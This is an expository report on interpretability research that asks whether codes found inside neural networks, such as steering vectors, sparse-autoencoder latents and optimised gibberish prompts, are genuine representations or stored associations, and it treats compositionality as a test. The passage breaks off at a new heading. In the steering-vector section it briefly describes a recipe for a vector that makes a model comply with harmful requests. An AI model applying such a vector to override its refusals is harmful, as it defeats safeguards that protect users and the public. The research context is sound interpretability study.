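# Compositionality as a test of whether a code found inside a neural network is a real representation

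## Codes that researchers find inside neural networks

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, consists of billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody writes down what any of them stands for. Researchers have found gibberish strings that make an image generator draw a particular thing, directions in a model's internal state that switch its answers from English to German, and units that respond mostly to text about one topic. In this report, a code is any string, activation pattern or direction found to go with some content or behaviour in a model.

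A code may stand for a concept, meaning that the model keeps information about the concept there and uses it. Or it may reflect a stored association, which links particular inputs to particular outputs but doesn't determine how the model handles new cases. One proposed way to tell these apart relies on compositionality, the property that the parts of a whole and the way they combine determine what the whole means or does. If a code stands for "bird", it should combine with codes for "red" or "two" in ways that researchers can predict in advance. How much this test can establish depends on what the codes are and how researchers obtain them.

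### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the transformer, the standard design for language models, in terms of a residual stream. The stream has one vector for each token position, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer applies a linear projection to the stream, computes something from the result, and adds its output back to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP layers (banks of artificial neurons) work on each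 position separately. At the end, the model converts the last vector into a score for every possible next token.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a given input, unlike its weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. The residual stream at one layer and one position is an activation vector, with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Rotating the whole space, and rotating every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect any single entry to mean anything in particular. If the vector represents concepts, they lie along directions in the space that researchers have to find.

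### The linear representation hypothesis

Most methods for finding such directions start from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts as directions in activation space and combine them by addition. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, give the form that work on sparse autoencoders usually assumes:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $b$ is a constant offset, $d_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, and $f_i$ is a nonnegative number measuring how strongly concept $i$ is present. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Under the hypothesis, the headline's activation vector is a sum of directions for tennis, the two players, a championship match, an event in England, a decisive victory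 and so on. $f_i$ is zero for nearly every other concept the model has.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah pointed out that earlier definitions, including one he had co-written, combined two claims: that each concept takes up a single dimension, and that concepts behave linearly. He splits linearity into "composition as addition" (the vector for two concepts together is the sum of the vectors for each) and "intensity as scaling" (a stronger presence of a concept means a longer vector in the same direction). Olah thinks the field could give up the claim about single dimensions. For example, the days of the week might form a continuous curve, with midnight on Tuesday lying between Tuesday and Wednesday. He thinks losing linearity would be much worse and would send researchers "back to the drawing board".

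So composition is part of the hypothesis itself, which makes it awkward to use as a test. A method built on the assumption that codes add up will find codes that do, at least on the data it was fitted to.

### Superposition

If every concept's direction had to be at right angles to every other, a stream with 4,096 dimensions could hold only 4,096 concepts, which seems far too few. Elhage and colleagues noticed a similar shortage of dimensions in 2021. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about a hundred times more neurons than the stream has dimensions. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the model uses more directions than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap.

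For example, let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ be directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each standing for one concept. The reading for a concept is the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction, with any negative result replaced by zero. If only concept 1 is present, at strength 1, the dot products are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, so the readings are exactly right. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present, each at strength 1, the dot products are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, so the readings give the right pair at half the right strength. If all three are present at strength 1, the vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as for no concept at all.

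The activations add in all three cases, consistent with the hypothesis. But the concepts become harder to read from the activations as more of them are present at once, because of what researchers call interference. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only when concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. When most features were active most of the time, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important features, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When features were rare, the networks stored extra ones, and five equally important features ended up at the corners of a pentagon. The final step, which sets negative values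 to zero, was essential because a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over from these toy networks to real models.

Superposition has two consequences for researchers looking for codes. First, several descriptions fit the same activation. In the triangle, the three directions sum to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged. For example, strengths of $(1,0,0)$ and $(3,2,2)$ give the same vector. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, note that infinitely many combinations fit whenever concepts outnumber dimensions. Picking one requires an extra assumption, usually sparsity.

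The other consequence is that a concept could be present as a direction in a model while every linear readout of it is poor. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation (the activation is a weighted sum of directions) from linear accessibility (a dot product is enough to read each weight back, up to a small error). With $m$ concepts of which at most $k$ are active, a nonlinear decoder needs on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions, whereas a linear one needs roughly $k^2$ times a logarithm. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate about 920 dimensions for the nonlinear decoder and about 20,000 for the linear one. A typical residual stream has 4,096. These figures indicate only scale, because the formulas leave out constant factors. Garg and colleagues also show that the direction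 that writes a concept into the activation need not be the best direction for reading it out, so it is slightly imprecise to speak of "the" direction for a concept.

### Steering vectors

The simplest code to extract is a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, use the standard recipe. To get a vector that makes a model comply with harmful requests, they ran 260 harmful and 260 harmless instructions through it and recorded the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the answer begins. Then they averaged each set and subtracted:

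$$v = \mu_a - \mu_b$$

To apply the vector, they scaled it to length one and added $\alpha v$ to the activation $h$ at that layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. To get a vector that shortens answers, they contrasted prompts with the same prompts plus an instruction such as "Be concise".

Variants differ mainly in what they average. Activation Addition uses a single pair of contrasting prompts, while Contrastive Activation Addition uses many (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). The method in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) instead averages over sample outputs, 50 that show the concept and 50 that lack or oppose it.

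The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever the two sets share. It leaves everything that differs between them on average, which may be more than the experimenter intended. Harmful and harmless instructions, for example, also differ in topic, vocabulary and whether the model is about to refuse. Or the pairs may have no common difference. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), when the differences for individual pairs point in inconsistent directions, their average approximates the behaviour badly and steers the model unreliably. The subtraction still yields a vector in that case, and scaling the vector to length one discards the size of the original difference.

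### Sparse autoencoders

To make a steering vector one has to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Bolik and colleagues, it has an encoder and a decoder:

$$F(x) = \tau\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d F(x) + b_d$$

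The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix $W_e$ and applies a function $\tau$ that sets most results to zero. The remaining values $F(x)$ correspond to the strengths $f_i$. The decoder adds up the learned directions, which are the columns of $W_d$, to produce $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original activation. Each learned unit is called a latent. It is better to reserve "feature" for the concept that a latent is supposed to track, because whether it tracks one is in question.

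Training adjusts the matrices to minimise a loss, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|F(x)\|_1\,\big]$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds up the strengths of all the latents, so every active latent increases the loss. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values. In both cases, the designer builds in sparsity as the extra assumption that superposition made necessary.

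These dictionaries are large. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and by mid-2024 Anthropic had trained an SAE with 13 million latents. That is too many to label by hand, so researchers usually collect the passages that activate a latent most, have a language model write a short description of the latent, and score the description by how well a model can use it to predict where the latent fires.

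### Gibberish prompts

Some codes are inputs that anyone with access to a model can type. A gibberish prompt, for example, means nothing to a human reader but reliably produces some particular content. People find these prompts by trying odd strings on a model, perhaps including garbled lettering from its own pictures, and keeping the ones that give consistent results. They found the supposed secret vocabulary of the image generator DALL-E 2 this way.

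The other route is optimisation. A researcher picks a target, such as a high probability for a certain reply, and starts from an arbitrary run of tokens. A program uses the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the target score, to estimate which token swaps would help. It tries a batch of swaps, keeps the best and repeats. Nothing in this process favours readable text unless the researcher adds a reward for it, so the resulting strings usually look like noise.

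### A result every time

All of these methods return something whether or not the model has the concept. Two averages almost always differ, training an SAE always produces a dictionary, and a search over strings always returns the best string it has found.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially with the larger models, labels for the resulting latents scored about as well as labels for latents from the trained models. The randomised models' latents were simpler and tended to fire on one or a few tokens. This makes sense because a random network still passes along which token it received, and "fires on this token" is an easy label to get right. *The Dead Salmons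 of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent social perception in a dead fish, collects similar results for other methods. In one, a classifier trained on the activations of a randomised network predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

The problem is different in a trained model, where the concepts may well be present but the SAE misses them. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each accounted for 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. On real models, SAEs with some parts held at or near random values did nearly as well as fully trained ones on the standard measures, with label scores of 0.87 against 0.90.

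Other evidence suggests that SAE features are not arbitrary. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on two large embedding models and found that about 70% of the features in the SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents reappeared in every larger one, up to 131,072 latents. But this recurrence could also come from regularities in the text used to train every SAE, and it does not show that the model uses these directions.

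Labels are also limited because people usually write them from the passages where the latent fires. Those passages can show whether the concept is present when the latent is active, but not whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present. Anthropic researchers tested the latter for several well-known features by having a model search a broad set of texts for the concept, and found that the features did not match their labels perfectly. A latent labelled "brain sciences" may cover only some of that topic, while other latents cover the rest. In the worst case, the label fits only the examples that someone looked at.

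A code that passes on every example may still not represent the concept it appears to. In a 2023 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Olah describes a toy network whose features are pairs of a colour and a shape, with no separate feature for red. A linear probe (a classifier that reads activations by a weighted sum) can still detect red by adding up the features for pairs that contain it. The same probe would work in a network that has one feature for red and others for the shapes. On pairs that both networks have learned, the two readings of "red" could be indistinguishable. This leaves open when such a code stands for the concept, and whether one could find out by trying it in a combination that nobody used to find it.

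## Representation and stored association

People in machine learning often call any intermediate activation a representation. By that definition, every code found in a model's activations is a representation, so there is nothing to test. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly, for states whose content helps explain what a system does.

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property (information), the system must use that information to perform its task (use), and it must be possible in principle for the activations to get the property wrong on some input (misrepresentation). Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) lists four conditions. An internal state must carry information about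 a feature (information), the system must be able to exploit that information (exploitability), exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature (behaviour), and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour (role). *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing notions of representation from several fields into three levels: states that carry information, states that hold useful information in a usable format, and states that the system uses.

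Harding's list offers building blocks for a theory. Yetman claims that the four conditions are jointly sufficient, but doesn't claim that they are necessary. Baker and colleagues don't rank their levels, because each suits different research.

A researcher can find a direction that tracks French text by subtracting a language model's average activation on English passages from its average on French ones. The dot product of a new activation with this direction is usually high for French and low for English. Does the model represent French along this direction?

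### Carrying information

All three lists start with information, in the statistical sense of mutual information:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $Z$ is the language of the passage, $h$ is the activation, and $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty. If half the passages are French, $H(Z)$ is one bit. If knowing the activation leaves an average uncertainty of 0.1 bits, the activation carries 0.9 bits about the language. Researchers usually check this by training a probe on some passages and testing it on others, since low error implies that the activation carries at least a certain amount of information about the language.

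The French direction passes this test, but so does almost anything. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a model's contextual embeddings contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. Processing a sentence can't add information about the property. The tokens already determine whether a text is French before the first layer computes anything.

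The information a state carries also doesn't settle what the state is about. A state that correlates with French also correlates with accented letters and mentions of Paris. At the least demanding level that Baker and colleagues describe, it represents all of these, much as a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

### Using it

Requiring information to be in a usable format excludes some states that merely contain it. The retina's output contains the information needed to identify an object, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing, whereas a linear probe can read the object's identity from later visual areas. The French direction is itself a linear readout, so it passes this check too. But the check relies on the researcher's guess about what the rest of the network can decode, and a readable state may have no effect on anything downstream.

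Showing that a system uses the information in an activation requires intervening on the activation. Harding proposes removing the information, leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, and checking whether the system does worse at its task. For example, one could remove the component along the French direction while the model reads a French novel, and check whether it gets worse at predicting the next word.

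One difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers decode the information. Harding therefore requires the intervention to reduce the information available to every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for those layers (roughly, probes that are linear and no bigger than necessary). Another difficulty is that the same activation carries information about topic, grammar and much else, and an intervention that damaged this too would make the predictions worse for the wrong reason.

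Yetman adds that the use must fit the content. Someone could use a map of Toronto to navigate or to soak up spilled milk, but only navigation exploits what the map shows about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink because its owner doesn't use that information. Similarly, the French direction might carry information about which websites supplied the training text without representing that.

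Yetman calls behaviour robust if small changes in circumstances, real or hypothetical, wouldn't disrupt it. A model that uses the direction to reply in French should do so for a legal letter, a recipe or a message without accents. Harding ties representation to a particular task, so "represents French when predicting the next word" and "represents French when translating" are separate findings. Yetman thinks this is too narrow, because having a map of Toronto should help explain trips between any two points in the city.

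### Being wrong

Harding includes misrepresentation because explanations of failures often depend on it. In one of Harding's hypothetical examples, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A natural explanation is that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb, which only makes sense if some internal state can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

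Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a test in which one patches the information from an input that has the property into the activations for an input that lacks it, then checks whether the model becomes predictably more likely to mistake the second input for one that has the property. For the French direction, one would patch the reading from a French passage into the activations for an English one and check whether the model continues in French.

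The same mistake could happen without patching. Suppose an English menu full of French dish names produces a high reading. On a purely statistical view, this is not an error, because the state reliably tracks "French text or English menus with French dish names". Calling it an error requires a further standard. Baker and colleagues find no such standard at the level of information. At the level of usability, the standard comes from an assumption about the system's task or its decoder. At the level of actual use, researchers can trace a particular failure to the state, such as the model answering an English-speaking diner in French.

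The possibility of misrepresentation also affects which notion of information to use. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, carrying information is factive, so a state can carry the information that a text is French only if the text is French. If representing something always required this, misrepresentation would be impossible. Mutual information avoids the problem because it is an average over many passages, so a state can have high mutual information with the language of the text and still be wrong about a particular passage.

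Yetman drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that a representation's accuracy doesn't by itself explain success or failure. Someone who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A map that gets only the highways right works fine for a driver who stays on them. Yetman also points out that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false.

These cases show that a representation's effects depend on the rest of the system, but not that a state can represent something without being able to get it right or wrong. Both maps can be wrong about Toronto. Another reason to keep the criterion for codes found by researchers is that anyone who labels a direction "French" must then say which high readings would be mistakes. A representation, then, is an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses for that information, and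 that can be wrong about it.

### Representing French and having the concept

None of these conditions covers how representations combine. Suppose a model has a French direction and a formality direction that each pass every check above on ordinary text, but the model relies on a third, unrelated state for formal French. The French direction could still meet Harding's criteria and the requirement of actual use on a task made up of ordinary text.

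Yetman's robustness condition comes closest to ruling this out, since formality might count as a small change in circumstances. But Yetman accepts that robustness depends on the task and the environment and has no universal limits, so the condition doesn't settle which combinations the code has to work for. A tidy format doesn't guarantee that the code will work for them either. Baker and colleagues cite a finding by Montero and colleagues that disentangling a network's representations (roughly, giving separate factors separate parts of the code) doesn't necessarily improve its performance on new combinations.

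Composition would mainly add evidence that the same state plays the same role alongside many different contents. This bears on whether the system has the concept, which is a stronger claim than that it represents something. The metal strip in an old thermostat plausibly represents temperature, since it bends with the temperature, switches the heating on and off, and gives a false reading for the room when the sun shines on it. But a thermostat can't combine temperature with anything else, such as yesterday or the kitchen next door, and few people would say that it has the concept of temperature. Many philosophers think concepts have to be recombinable, a requirement that Gareth Evans called the Generality Constraint.

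A French direction that didn't combine with anything could therefore still represent French, but the case for saying the model has the concept would be weak. Yetman argues only for representation and leaves open whether language models have concepts.

### What counts as a stored association

The rival explanation for a code is that it is a stored association. The pure form of stored association is a lookup table, a finite list of pairs $(x, y)$. The system returns the paired $y$ for any $x$ on the list, but the list determines no answer for any other $x$. Yetman's example is a multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 and can't give 13 × 12.

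The entries are also independent of one another. If a picture generator worked from a table, changing its entry for "cat in watercolour" would leave "cat in oils" unchanged. If it had one shared code for cats, changing that code would affect cats in every style.

Real networks are unlikely to be this tidy. Some critics compare language models to fuzzy tables, which group similar inputs together and give them similar outputs. In Yetman's illustration, an English–French translator groups words by their pairs of adjacent letters. The translator has never seen "kitty", but "kitty" shares three letter pairs with "kitten", so it correctly answers *chaton*. Yetman argues that a fuzzy table like this isn't an alternative to representation, because the translator represents features of its input and uses them.

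That seems right, but the features are letter pairs and don't represent anything about cats. "Kitchen" also shares three letter pairs with "kitten", so the translator renders it as *chaton* too, unless its list contains a better match. The translator generalises beyond its list, but it lacks the code that someone impressed by its handling of "kitty" might attribute to it.

Whether a state is a stored association also depends on which part of its content is in question. A state that responds only to French legal text could represent French legal text, while its link to French in general is just one of many stored associations. A single network can also use both representations and stored associations. Yetman doesn't deny that language models sometimes look answers up, and cites evidence that networks can hold individual training examples in superposition, as well as general features.

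### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no behaviour, however good, can rule out that a system is using a lookup table. He considered the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which.

Block imagines programmers who give a machine a list of every possible conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next message, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine can reply sensibly for the whole hour, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows is that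 of its programmers.

For any finite test of a code, some lookup table gives the right answer to every case. Keeping a combination out of the procedure that found the code doesn't rule out such a table, because the table may contain that combination anyway.

The obvious objection is the table's size. Block's own rough figure is $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gets about $10^{17{,}500}$ nodes for a version arranged as a tree. The volume of the observable universe is about $10^{185}$ in the smallest units physicists use. Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how much a memorising machine could store and transmit under the laws of physics. A blog post on the result, *in support of behavioral tests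 of intelligence* (2015), puts the longest test such a machine could pass at a few seconds.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. The reply works for that purpose, but someone studying a code in a trained network wants to know how that particular network produces its answers, and a table that couldn't physically exist is not a serious candidate. Behaviour can still be evidence, even though Block's argument shows that it can't be proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how big the table would have to be and where its entries would have come from.

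McDermott also disputes the comparison with a toaster. He argues that if a computer model of a mind were possible, automatic program transformations could unfold it into such a table, and it isn't obvious that the table would lack whatever mental states the original had. Even so, a table produced this way would cover only the cases it lists.

### Counting entries

McDermott gives an example of the smallest step away from a table. The judge introduces himself as Pradeep and warns that he will check later whether the machine remembers his name. An exhaustive table needs a separate branch for every possible name, while a program with one storage slot for the name needs only a single branch.

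As more things vary, a table grows much faster than a code with parts. If a picture generator can draw 100 objects in 100 styles, a table needs an entry for each pair, which makes $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ entries. A code with parts needs $100 + 100 = 200$ entries and a rule for combining them. If the generator also handles 100 colours, the table grows to a million entries and the code with parts to 300.

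All the parts can also appear in a set of examples far smaller than the number of combinations. With 100 objects and 100 styles, pairing every object with one fixed style and every style with one fixed object gives 199 different pairs, which leaves 9,801 of the 10,000 combinations for testing.

Suppose that the generator works from a table with 2,000 of the 10,000 entries, and that it almost never guesses a missing entry correctly. If a researcher tests ten combinations at random, the chance that the table contains all ten is about $0.2^{10}$, or one in ten million. Success on all ten would therefore be strong evidence against a table of that size. It would be weak evidence against a table with 9,000 entries, since $0.9^{10}$ is about 0.35. It would take around 50 successes to bring that chance down to half a percent.

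Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns the same contrast into a definition. A system memorises if the length of its description grows with the number of outputs it can produce, and knows if the description stays the same length while the outputs multiply without limit. By Choi's count, a table of products up to 100 × 100 takes 70,000 bits. A table up to 10 × 10, plus rules for carrying and for splitting numbers into digits, takes about 800 and covers numbers of any length. (Choi allows seven bits per entry, which is too few for products as large as 10,000, but the correct figure would only widen the gap.)

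Choi's criterion concerns what happens as the domain grows without limit, but a test of 100 objects and 100 styles has only 10,000 pairs. That is a small table for a network with billions of weights, so lack of room is a weak argument against the network using one. A better argument is that a trained network can fill a table only from its training data, whereas Block's programmers wrote every entry in advance. If a combination never appeared in training, a pure table has no entry for it.

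### Combinations the model has already seen

It therefore matters whether a combination was held out only from the data used to fit a direction or also from the model's training data. A researcher might fit a French direction only on news articles and then test it on recipes. Success shows that the direction wasn't tied to news. But if the model was trained on much of the web, its training data already included French recipes, and it could have stored them separately.

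When training data covers most combinations, a model with separate codes for objects and styles would succeed on a typical one, but so would a model with a nearly complete table of combinations. Testing the few combinations missing from the data would help distinguish the two models, but for a large model it is hard to know which combinations are missing.

One solution is to control the training data. Yetman describes an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on transcripts of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. They then retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the game tree, and tested it on games from the whole tree. It made legal moves 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the original, which a table of memorised games can't explain.

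Researchers working with a model that someone else trained can instead invent combinations that nobody is likely to have written down. In a study Yetman also reports, Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples of colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right answer was among its top three guesses 34% of the time. They then rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had the wrong name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36% on this version, but only 13% when they shuffled the names at random, which destroyed those relations. Memorised pairs of codes and names would have been useless in the rotated version, so the model must have been using the relations in some way, although it was still wrong most of the time.

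Even a clean result of this kind rules out only a lookup table. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who picks up her children by a route she has never taken. She may have a map, but she may also have tried every street, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. Language models can use similar shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT tended to predict that one sentence implied another if the first contained all the words of the second. This rule isn't a lookup table, because it applies to sentences the model has never seen, and it often gives the right answer. But under this rule, "birds eat bugs" would also imply "bugs eat birds".

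## What it means for a code to compose

"Birds eat bugs" and "bugs eat birds" contain the same three words, so the difference in meaning must come from their arrangement. This is why the principle of compositionality, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), includes an expression's structure as well as the meanings of its constituents.

The logician Richard Montague gave the principle a mathematical form in 1970. Let $m$ assign a meaning to every expression, and let $F$ be a rule of grammar that builds a complex expression out of simpler ones. The assignment is compositional if every such rule has a matching operation $G$ on meanings:

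$$m(F(e_1,\dots,e_k)) = G(m(e_1),\dots,m(e_k))$$

The meanings of the parts and the operation $G$ are then enough to work out the meaning of the whole. Idioms seem to be exceptions, since the idiomatic meaning of "Mary kicked the bucket" doesn't follow from the meanings of its words. For codes in a neural network, the expressions are combinations of codes, and their "meaning" is whatever the researcher measures, such as an activation vector or the model's output.

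### Productivity and systematicity

Compositionality is easily confused with two abilities it would explain, productivity and systematicity. Productivity is the ability to handle an unlimited number of complex expressions, including new ones. A system is systematic if, when it can handle one combination of parts, it can also handle related combinations. Systematicity was central to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of neural networks. They argued that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and that minds therefore need representations with reusable parts.

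Neither productivity nor systematicity guarantees compositionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of chess notation, where "Nb5" records that a knight moves to square b5 but not which knight or where it comes from. A reader who has followed the game can usually work this out, even if the game is new to them. Their understanding is productive and systematic, yet the parts of "Nb5" don't determine the move. (One could save compositionality by saying that "Nb5" only means "some knight moves to b5" and that the reader infers the rest.) A language model can also draw on the rest of its context, so when two codes work well together, the prompt may explain some of their success.

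Systematicity also comes in degrees. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic system handles new combinations of familiar words if each word is in a grammatical position it occupied in training. A quasi-systematic system can also do this inside embedded clauses. A strongly systematic system handles words in positions they never occupied in training, such as "birds" as an object after appearing only as a subject. Adding two familiar steering vectors at their usual layer is closest to the weak level, because only the pairing is new.

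### Vectors, readings and behaviour

We can look for composition in the vectors, in a probe's readings, and in the model's behaviour. The vectors compose if a fixed rule, usually addition, combines the vectors for "red" and "square" into the activation for "red square". The readings compose if a probe trained to detect red in squares and circles also detects it in triangles. The behaviour composes if the model gives the right output for a new combination, for example by drawing a red triangle on request.

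Vectors can add perfectly while the readings fail, as with the three directions 120 degrees apart that cancel when all three concepts are present.

The connection is closer in the opposite direction, from generalization to structure. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove that if a model is trained in the standard way and its readouts meet their requirements for transferring to unseen combinations, its vectors must be sums of one component per concept, with the components for different concepts at right angles. They found this structure only partially in three families of vision models (CLIP, SigLIP and DINO), and models with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

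Being able to decode the right variables from a network doesn't guarantee that the network will generalise. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, who trained a transformer on problems whose hidden variables recombine in systematic ways. A decoder could recover the variables from the activations, but the model failed on new kinds of combination. It succeeded only after the researchers added a second network that took the decoded variables as an explicit input. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) reports a similar failure in transformers with a bottleneck that encouraged them to extract a task's hidden variables. The transformers extracted the variables, but the later processing had difficulty using them for robust predictions.

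CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, shows the same gap for attributes and objects. To match captions correctly, it has to distinguish a red cube beside a blue sphere from a blue cube beside a red sphere. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), linear probes could read which attribute went with which object from either the image embeddings or the text embeddings, even though no attribute–object pair appeared in both the training and test sets. But CLIP didn't use this information when it compared an image with a caption, which the paper attributes to poor alignment between the image and text embeddings.

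Doing well on a behavioural test is weak evidence about the vectors if the test has an easier solution. SCAN, a test of compositional behaviour, asks models to translate commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions. Bastings and colleagues argued that simple modelling tricks are enough to do well on it. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) identifies another problem in tasks that chain operations on a list. Sorting a list and then finding its most common element gives the same answer as finding the most common element without sorting. If different chains in the training and test sets reduce to the same function, a model trained only on final answers can appear to compose. How much the sets overlapped in this way strongly predicted how well these models did.

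Sometimes a model's internals match its behaviour. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers in modular arithmetic (where totals wrap around, as on a clock), with some numbers given directly and others through variables. The models handled combinations of variables and numbers that were missing from their training data. The same MLP module did the addition whether a number came directly or through a variable. This shared module explains the models' success on these combinations, which the outputs alone couldn't have established.

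### Interaction

To say how far two codes are from simply adding up, researchers need a measure of what the separate effects leave unexplained. Let $g$ be some measured effect, with the first digit showing whether code 1 is on and the second whether code 2 is on. The interaction is the second difference:

$$\Delta = g(11) - g(10) - g(01) + g(00)$$

Suppose $g$ is the rise in some score above its normal level, so $g(00) = 0$. Code 1 alone raises the score by 2, and code 2 alone raises it by 3. If both together raise it by 5, then $\Delta = 5 - 2 - 3 + 0 = 0$, and there is no interaction. If both raise it by 9, then $\Delta = 9 - 2 - 3 + 0 = 4$. The $g(00)$ term matters when $g$ is the score itself and its normal level isn't zero. If the score is 1 with neither code, 3 with code 1, 4 with code 2 and 6 with both, then $\Delta = 6 - 3 - 4 + 1 = 0$, but leaving out $g(00)$ would give an interaction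 of −1.

The result also depends on the scale. Suppose the odds of some answer start at 1, one code doubles them, the other triples them, and both together multiply them by six. The interaction is $6 - 2 - 3 + 1 = 2$ on the odds scale but zero on a logarithmic scale. A researcher who picks the scale after seeing the results can sometimes make an interaction appear or disappear.

An interaction (a nonzero $\Delta$) rules out addition on the chosen scale, but the codes may still compose by some other fixed rule. In the odds example, multiplication predicts the joint effect exactly.

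When $g$ is a vector, one computes $\Delta$ entry by entry. If $\Delta$ is zero for the activations, it is also zero for every linear readout of them, but it can become nonzero after a nonlinear step, and most of a network's later steps are nonlinear. Suppose an activation starts at 0, one code raises it by 2, another raises it by 3, and both together raise it by 5. If the next layer outputs only the excess over 4, the output is 0 with neither code, 0 with either one alone, and 1 with both, so $\Delta$ is 1 for the output although it was 0 for the activation. This is one reason why researchers testing whether sparse autoencoder features keep their effects in combination have to specify where they measure those effects.

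### Who eats whom

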